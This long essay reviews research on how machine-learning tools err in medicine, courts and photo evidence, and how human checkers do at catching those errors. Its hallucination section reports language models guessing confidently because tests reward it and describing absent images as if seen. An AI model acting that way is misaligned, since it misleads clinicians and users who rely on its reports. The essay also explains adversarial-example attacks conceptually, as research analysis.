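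Developers can also choose the wrong outcome to predict. Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complicated needs and have used software to choose whom to invite. No database records need directly, so the developers of one widely used tool predicted what each patient would cost instead.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined this tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic selection. In a simulation that moved sicker Black patients ahead of healthier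 white ones, their share rose to 46.5%.

Checking calibration would not have caught the mistake, because the tool was well calibrated for cost. An accountant who ranked patients by their bills would have made the same mistake, but a nurse who had met two equally ill patients would be unlikely to think one needed less help because the hospital had spent less on her.

Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of cost and health instead of cost alone, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The repair was easy once somebody had found the fault, but there is no general method for making such repairs. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so even a count of diagnosed illnesses, which seems better than cost, can understate how sick they are. Courts face the same difficulty when they use arrests as a measure of crime.

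Zhang and Coston studied the effects of past decisions partly because there is a definite way to fix them in the code, and they leave proxy outcomes to later research. They also cite an Anthropic experiment that suggests people may not catch a bad choice of target. The researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour one outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts working with the agents selected that measure.

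### Equal scores, different rules

Even with the right target and accurate records, the data may not determine which rule a tool learns. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with collapsed lungs, 90 of whom have a chest drain. One model flags every patient with a drain. Another uses the edge of the lung and detects 90% of collapsed lungs, whether or not the patient has a drain. If neither model produces false alarms, they have the same sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the first model detects none of the collapsed lungs, while the second still detects 90%.

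D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained copies of the same network on the same data and changed only the random numbers used in training, such as those that set the starting weights. In one experiment, the copies detected diabetic eye disease about equally well in a standard test, but differed much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who trained one copy and ran only the standard test would not have known how well it worked with that camera.

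This problem is separate from overfitting, because all of these copies did well on new cases from the same source. A larger test set from that source would therefore measure their shared score more precisely but wouldn't show which copy to use.

In the 2026 pathology results, Phikon-v2 and another foundation model, GenBio-PathFM, had average scores of 54.1 and 54.0 on 63 medical tasks before any extra training. On the robustness index, Phikon-v2 scored 0.47 and GenBio-PathFM 0.89. A buyer who looked only at the medical tasks would have had no reason to prefer either model. The two have different designs and training data, so the comparison is looser than D'Amour's, but it is closer to the choice that a hospital faces.

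The extra training that Filiot and colleagues used is one way to specify more. It requires the model to treat slides of the same tissue alike whichever scanner produced them, which ordinary training did not. Somebody has to think of each such requirement first, and although years of research had made scanner differences an obvious problem to address, the inverted colours at Mount Sinai were not an obvious one.

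### Many tiny changes

In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. They called such pictures *adversarial examples*. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. Adding a faint pattern to the photograph made the network classify it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

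Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Somebody who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score, by ε Σ |wᵢ| in total.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zech and colleagues used, has 50,176 pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The score then rises by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 2. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, that is enough to move a probability from 27% to 73%.

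Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by only about 0.009, because their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise but still fail when the changes follow a deliberate pattern, and tests with noisy images will not reveal this weakness.

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that the number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation. A larger image increases the model's original score as well as the change in it, so the change may be no bigger in proportion. They argued that a model is vulnerable when the boundary between its categories lies very close to the training images, which depends on what the model has learned. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why models learn such boundaries.

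*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) attributes such errors to faint patterns in images that people don't notice but that help predict the category, even in new images. The paper calls these patterns "non-robust features" because a tiny change can reverse them. Training keeps them because they improve accuracy.

To test this, the researchers made faint changes to pictures so that a network classified each one as some other, randomly chosen category, and then relabelled the pictures to match. A picture that looked like a dog to any person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal ones. It classified about 63% of them correctly, when chance would have given 10% with ten categories, so the faint changes must have carried real information about the categories.

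Critics soon narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new one nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are faults in a particular model. Gabriel Goh found that traces of ordinary, visible features had leaked into the altered pictures and could explain part of the 63%, though networks still beat chance in a second version of the experiment that avoided this. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the faint patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. They concluded that the patterns are closer to shortcuts of one training method than to real features of the world. Some adversarial examples probably come from useful patterns that people can't see, but not all do.

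Developers can make a model more resistant by training it on attacked images, although this usually lowers its accuracy on normal ones. The extra training for pathology models, which was meant to deal with scanners and stains, also made them more resistant. Their average score on a measure of vulnerability to attack fell from 35 to 26, and all ten models improved. But the results ranged from 8 to 39, so most of the models were still easy to attack.

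For a hospital, images altered to fool the tool are a less pressing danger than shortcuts, because scanners don't calculate the worst possible change to an image. They matter most when somebody would gain from a wrong answer, such as a clinic that is paid more for a serious diagnosis.

### Confident answers far from the training data

People often notice when a case is unlike anything they have seen, but many learned tools have no step that checks for this. Suppose a regression fitted to patients aged 20 to 90 gives a log-odds of dying of 0.05 × (age − 80). A 60-year-old then has a predicted risk of 27%. If a clerk types 700 instead of 70, the log-odds are 31 and the predicted risk is almost exactly 100%. A nurse would correct the typing error, but the formula gives a more confident prediction than it would for a patient of any realistic age. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that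 the confidence of a common type of neural network similarly approaches 100% as inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that a model that learns to imitate text and always answers will inevitably make some confident false statements. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from their name, so it can answer reliably only if it has memorised the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear just once, the paper's argument implies that it will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

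A model could still answer "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this because a right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get none. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

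The paper proposes subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating t in the instructions. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if its answer is more than 90% likely to be right. The doctors who use a 10% threshold for ovarian tumours rely on the same arithmetic.

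OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions, compared with −4 for the GPT-5 model.

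A medical test penalised caution even more clearly. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) took 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image, and removed the images. Random guessing would score 20%. Several models scored well above that. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which was the only sensible response but was graded as a failure.

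Better grading may not be enough, because a model can also fail to detect that its input is missing, whereas a radiologist who opened an empty file would ask for the scan. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. With instructions of the kind that testers commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that were missing, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than normal results.

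On six standard tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when given the questions without the images. Some of that accuracy comes from clues in the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

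When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. Kalai's argument concerns models that guess because guessing is rewarded, but a model that was only guessing should have done about as well whether or not it was told the image was missing. The invented images therefore seem to have a further cause, and penalising wrong guesses might not remove it.

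More recent systems show the same confidence. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real patient cases, and 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The systems tended to stop reading an image after the first finding, and their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The cases were deliberately unusual, so the results don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary practice.

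Developers can add a second model to detect likely errors in the first. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested a second model that used only the probabilities the first gave to each category. When the second model predicted a serious error, it switched the answer, for example from benign to malignant. Confusions between benign and malignant fell by 34% for skin lesions and 13% for prostate tissue.

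The paper calls these errors "non-human", but doctors also mistake malignant lesions for benign ones, as it partly acknowledges. Its pet photographs are a better test of strange errors, since few people confuse a cat with a dog. The first model confused the two in 1,843 of 18,500 pictures, and the correction removed only about 8% of those errors. A second model that receives only the first one's probabilities has little information for finding mistakes when the first gives its wrong answers probabilities as high as its correct ones.

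## Measuring how machine errors differ from human errors, and whether people can foresee them

A checker can catch a tool's error only if it doesn't make the same error. Before choosing a checker, a hospital or a court therefore needs to know how often the tool and the checker are wrong on the same cases, and how much of that overlap exceeds what chance would produce.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. Two judges, human or machine, get the same cases, and the researcher records only whether each was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of cases on which both were right or both were wrong. If the judges have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Error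 consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, and negative if their errors overlap less than that.

Suppose two judges are each 90% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They disagree on the other 10% of cases, and because they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on half of those. Each judge is wrong on 10% of all cases, so both are wrong on 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated.

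Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa in terms of copying. When two judges are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. The two judges above overlap as much as if one had copied 44% of the other's answers.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the two judges differ in accuracy. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time and another 70%. Even if the second makes every error the first makes, they disagree on 25% of cases, and kappa is only 0.22. A tool that is never wrong would have a kappa of 0 with every doctor, even though it makes no strange errors. A low kappa is a sign of strange errors only if the tool makes a fair number of errors and is about as accurate as people.

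### A person or a second network

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 image-recognition networks that had all learned from the same large collection of photographs. Both groups sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

On these pictures, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of only 0.07 with people. So did CORnet-S, a network designed to work more like the brain's visual system. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, so they mostly made the same errors.

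The next table shows how much such differences would matter to someone choosing a checker. It applies these kappas to 1,000 hypothetical cases. Both judges are 90% accurate, so the first judge makes 100 errors.

| First judge and checker | Kappa | Errors the checker shares | Errors the checker could catch | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges with unrelated errors | 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
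| A network and a person | 0.07 | 16 | 84 | 168 |
| A person and another person | 0.33 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| A network and a similar network | 0.71 | 74 | 26 | 52 |

A person could catch more than three times as many of the network's errors as a second, similar network could, even though the person and the second network are equally accurate. A human checker's advantage over a second model of the same kind grows as the tool's errors get stranger. The table assumes that the checker judges every case independently, but people often don't once they have seen the tool's answer.

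A checker whose errors differ from the tool's also disagrees with it more often, and somebody has to work out who is right each time. This can be a lot of work if the checker is less accurate than the tool. A person who is 70% accurate, with errors unrelated to the tool's, would catch 70 of its 100 errors but also object to 270 of its 900 correct answers. The similar network would catch only 26 errors but raise only 26 false objections. The person is probably the better checker if a missed error could kill somebody, and the network may be better if errors do little harm and every objection takes an hour to settle.

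### Whether the gap has closed

The networks in that experiment are now very old. A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared 90 people with 52 networks, including several newer types, on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks were at least as accurate as people on most sets, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

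The networks' errors had changed less than their accuracy. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall, but its errors matched theirs poorly. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, made errors more like people's. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 image sets, including sketches and silhouettes.

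The same researchers suggest that networks resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from similar data. Their evidence is that two networks of the same design trained on different pictures shared fewer errors than two networks of very different designs trained on the same pictures. If this holds for commercial tools, a hospital that buys its second tool from another company may still see many of the same errors, because both companies may have trained on the same public datasets.

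Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data to test how far chance could explain the results. They repeatedly resampled the recorded answers and recalculated kappa each time. The gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not. They also simulated pairs of equally accurate judges and found that even with 400 pictures, the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the human–machine gap. If a ranking of models by how human their errors are uses only a few hundred cases, it probably reflects noise to a large extent.

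Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong answer each judge gives. If a person labels a blurred cat a dog and a network labels it a lorry, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two judges chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. They sorted the distorted pictures by how hard people found them, since comparing errors on pictures that nobody can recognise shows very little.

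On mildly distorted pictures, people often made the same wrong guess as each other, and some models made that guess too. Some distortions evidently mislead people and models in the same way. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were often more accurate than older types on clear pictures, yet their errors on mildly distorted ones were the least like people's. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently humanlike errors, but their errors still overlapped with people's much less than people's errors overlapped with each other's.

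This is better evidence about image recognition in general than about the tools on sale in 2026. The pictures and human answers come from the 2021 collection, only four people saw each type and level of distortion, and none of the 31 models is one of the large commercial models that people now use.

### Fake photographs as evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether much more recent models could tell real photographs from fakes. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each made a fake version of every photograph, for a total of 1,200 fakes. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 images, and 136 members of the public judged 20 each, half of them real.

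People were right 65% of the time. They mistook 35% of the fakes for real photographs and 36% of the real photographs for fakes. The models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes.

Tan and colleagues then calculated how strongly each pair tended to be right and wrong on the same images. They used an ordinary correlation instead of kappa, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models, and from 0.26 to 0.34 for people paired with any one model.

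A vote among the four models would therefore help much less than one might hope. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If four models each caught 44% of the fakes and their errors were unrelated, only 9.9% of the fakes would have been missed by all four.

Much of that excess arises because some generators make much better fakes than others, and the same generators were hard for every model. The models caught an average of 98% of the images from an Alibaba generator, but only 6% of those from Google's best one. Based on the models' published detection rates, all four would still have missed about 29% of the fakes if their errors had been unrelated within each generator's images. The remaining ten percentage points come from particular images that were hard for all the models. The cause hardly matters to a court, because a careful forger will choose the best generator anyway.

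The low correlation between people and models must also be partly due to luck in individual answers, because each image in that comparison had fewer than three human verdicts on average. Most of the models' misses were not strange, either. People caught only 48.5% of the fakes from Google's best generator, no better than chance, so a model that missed one made an error that people often make too.

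A few misses fit the definition of a strange error better. One fake showed burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's output cited natural-looking textures and lighting. People also made errors that the models avoided. They rejected just over half of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in printed paper.

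People and models made different errors, so each could correct some of the other's. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong, while on 10.4% the reverse was true. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%, so even a perfect method for choosing between them would misjudge about one image in seven. No such method exists, and if a court threw out every photograph that members of the public doubted, it would exclude a third of the genuine ones.

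### Mistakes that people and models share

Research on everyday reasoning has found much more overlap between human and machine errors. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a missing word. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the missing word is whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often got it wrong. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

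People were right on 71% of the questions. When a second group of 70 people were later shown the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some even defended them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

The study sorted its questions into 11 categories, each asked in two forms. Across these 22 groups, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the performance of gemma-4-12b, a small Google model. That is very close, but this model matched people best among those tested, so a typical model would match less well. The match was also only moderate for individual questions within a category, which are what somebody checking a model's work needs to know about.

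The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 90% of the questions and GPT-5.2 on 87%, both well above people. Some loss of resemblance is unavoidable, because a model that makes few errors cannot share most of the errors of people who make many. But if models improve mainly by eliminating mistakes that people make, a larger share of their remaining errors will be ones people would not make.

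The results on pictures and on reasoning are compatible. The image networks learned from labelled photographs, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably pick up some of people's habits. Researchers have to measure how closely a tool's errors resemble people's on each task, because a result for one task is weak evidence about another.

People can more easily foresee human-like errors, because they can ask themselves where they would go wrong. But a human checker will also miss more of these errors, being prone to the same mistakes. A person who examines a case independently may spot a strange error at once, but is unlikely to know in advance which cases to examine.

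### Guessing where a model will fail

People usually decide for themselves which questions to give a language model, so the accuracy they get depends on how well they choose. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write this as

accuracy in use = Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of model f's use that goes to question x, and t is 1 if its answer f(x) is right and 0 if not. A standard benchmark replaces h with a fixed mixture of questions that is the same for every model.

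With this formula, a better model can give worse results. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic, while Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only the arithmetic questions, and every answer is right. When the user sees B solve an advanced problem, they assume it can do the basic ones too and give it all 300 questions, and a third of the answers are wrong.

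The user's assumption would be sensible about a person. Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalisation function* for this kind of inference, in which somebody sees a model's answer to one question and judges its chances on another. To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

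For most random pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first. The changes people made followed regular patterns. BERT, a small language model trained on the examples, predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the answer they had seen was right. It also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

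These regular habits sometimes misled people. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position each player on a football team held after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. A model scored well if people trusted it on questions it got right and distrusted it on questions it got wrong. For high-stakes uses, the score gave more weight to wrong answers. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right, each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one.

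| Model | Score for a user who needs to be 50% sure | Score for a user who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4, the strongest tested | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score in the first column and the worst in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that stronger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them on questions the models get wrong.

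That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap in the second column is only 0.013 and comes from 500 pairs of questions. The expectations were also BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not people's actual decisions, and they assumed that people had seen only one earlier answer. In practice, people can try a model many times before they rely on it for something important.

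The second column is more worrying, because it shows that people had very little idea where any of the eight models would fail. At that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people distrusted a model on the questions it got wrong. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 imply that, on average, people gave the models just over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. GPT-4's failures were at most slightly harder to foresee than the others'.

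All eight models are out of date, and people have had much more practice with language models since 2024. Newer models also make fewer errors, which gives people fewer chances to learn where they occur. Only repeating the survey with current models could show which of these changes matters more.

People who can't tell from the topic whether a model will fail might rely on its stated confidence. In the study of fake photographs, that would have misled them. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at 5, but only 29% of the time when it rated it at 7. People were right about 30% of the time at a confidence of 2 and 82% of the time at 7.

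The models' answers contained useful information that their stated confidence obscured. When Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence into a single score for how fake an image looked, Gemini 3 Flash had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for people. A developer with enough past cases could turn such scores into calibrated probabilities, but an ordinary user sees one confident answer at a time and could not do this.

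### Are machine errors random?

The errors of the two image networks and of the four models in the photograph study depended heavily on the case, whereas Schneier and Sanders argued in their 2025 essay that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points. If the errors had been random, two models would have been wrong on the same cases only as often as chance would produce, and kappa would have been close to 0. It was 0.71 for the two image networks, and the four models in the photograph study missed many of the same fakes.

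Language models can answer the same question differently when asked again, because they normally choose their words partly by chance. Tan and colleagues used a setting that removes nearly all of this variation, so their results concern only the errors that a model would make repeatedly.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the rules behind wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The wrong answers came from a group of more than 1,700 people and from several reasoning models with public weights.

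For each wrong answer, the researchers started from a short program that solved the puzzle correctly. A language model suggested small changes to the program, and the researchers kept only the versions that produced exactly the same wrong grid. In one puzzle, the right rule was to select the least common object, but a program that selected the rightmost object reproduced one of the wrong answers. Selecting the rightmost object fits the first two examples in the puzzle but not the third.

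This method reproduced about half of the wrong answers, for people and models alike. A few small changes are unlikely to match a whole grid by accident, so these answers probably came from a mistaken rule. Both people and models tended to oversimplify the rule or accept one that explained only some of the examples.

The other half of the wrong answers may have been random, or may have followed rules too far from the right one for the search to find. The researchers also removed human answers that looked like slips in filling in the grid, so the figure does not cover every kind of mistake. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that models' errors have no pattern.

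Schneier and Sanders called the errors "seemingly" random, which is a weaker claim than calling them random and holds up better. Vafa's results suggest that people have great difficulty predicting where a language model will fail, even though its failures follow patterns. Errors that follow an unfamiliar pattern look much like random ones to a user.

Combining the votes of several models largely cancels out random errors, but not errors the models share. A patterned error will also recur in every hospital that uses the tool, whereas a tired doctor's slip usually affects one patient. But once someone finds the pattern, developers can test for it in every copy of the tool and may be able to correct them all at once.

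## Whether a human check catches the errors

A person who makes different errors from a tool could in principle correct many of its mistakes. But the person also has to leave the tool's right answers alone, usually without knowing which ones are right. Researchers have tested how well people do this in medicine, in courts and in many laboratory tasks, and the results have mostly been modest.

### The arithmetic of overriding

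Suppose a tool is right with probability a. A checker corrects a share d of its wrong answers, and spoils a share f of its right ones by changing them to wrong ones. Together, the tool and the checker are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Suppose a tool is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and a human checker corrects 30 of its 50 errors. If the checker also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, that adds about 48 errors, and accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%. If the checker changes only 1% of them, accuracy rises to 97.05%.

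The checker does no good on balance once f reaches d(1 − a)/a. The next table gives this limit for a checker who always corrects 60% of errors.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Share of right answers the checker can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 25.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

A person whose checks greatly improve a mediocre tool's results can make a very good tool's results worse by checking in the same way. A hospital that upgrades its software but keeps its old checking routine may not notice if this happens.

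The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the 30 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 48 new ones were unnecessary operations, the doctors who count a missed cancer as nine times as bad would strongly prefer to have the checker.

### How good an exception has to be

In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday evening, even though he has a broken leg. This is the classic argument for letting people override a tool. Hardly anyone in the formula's data had a broken leg, so it could not have learned how one affects cinema-going. The usual reply is that people find such exceptions too often, as clinicians who were free to override formulas seem to have done.

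When a tool makes a yes-or-no prediction, overriding it improves accuracy only if the tool is more likely to be wrong than right about that particular case. A tool that is 95% accurate is right 19 times for every time it is wrong. To justify an override, whatever the checker has noticed must therefore be more than 19 times as common among the tool's errors as among its right answers. For a tool that is 80% accurate, it must be more than four times as common.

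A broken leg easily passes this test, but a defendant's failure to make eye contact almost certainly doesn't. Even if it were twice as common among the tool's errors as among its correct predictions, the tool would still be right about 19 of every 21 such defendants. A judge who overrode the tool for all of them would be using real information but making much worse decisions. The mid-Atlantic judges who jailed people because of an out-of-state address may have made a similar mistake.

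It is hard to get a radiologist to examine a scan as carefully after seeing a tool's answer as they would have without it. If they do, strange errors should be the easiest to override. When a tool reports no cancer and the radiologist can see a large, dense mass, the evidence against the tool is strong.

### People and tools together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

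People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation interested only in the measured score would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

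When people alone did better than the AI alone, combining the two beat either one (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of the two tasks described below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
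| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

According to the override formula, people must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers about hotel reviews to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which fits the results of both tasks.

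The comparison with the better of the two is somewhat harsh, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores. When a person and a tool are about equally good, the higher score is partly due to luck. This could explain some of the overall loss, but probably not all of the much larger loss where the AI was stronger.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer comparisons. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The result is more believable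 because it agrees with the earlier review, which was done by hand.

### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives median scores of 76% for the group with GPT-4 and 74% for the group without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8.

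GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. One of the researchers, Andrew Parsons, said in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that the team was surprised that adding a physician reduced accuracy. The size of the model's lead over physicians with reference works is very uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 30 points. The researchers wrote the model's prompts themselves, and the physicians may have asked it less useful questions. They may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why they gained so little.

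A second trial by many of the same researchers had better results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes how 92 physicians decided what to do next for the patients in five cases, such as whether to biopsy a mass now or wait. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). The physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone, as Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A model may help physicians more with treatment decisions than with diagnosis, but the two trials can't settle that because their tasks, scoring and physicians all differed.

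Language models improve doctors' diagnoses only slightly on average. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Tretow and colleagues, which pooled 42 studies and found a gain of g = 0.22. At that effect size, the average doctor with a language model would score better than about 59% of doctors without one. Most of the trials were simulations or had not yet been peer reviewed.

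A language model cleared for medical use in Europe improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy no more than their usual sources did. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested the model, Prof. Valmed, with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. Each physician diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual sources. Physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

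Following Prof. Valmed more faithfully would not have helped the doctors, because it was right only 33.3% of the time by itself, as MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports. Halving the time with no measurable loss of accuracy is useful, but with only about 120 answers in each group, the trial could not rule out a gain or loss of ten points in accuracy.

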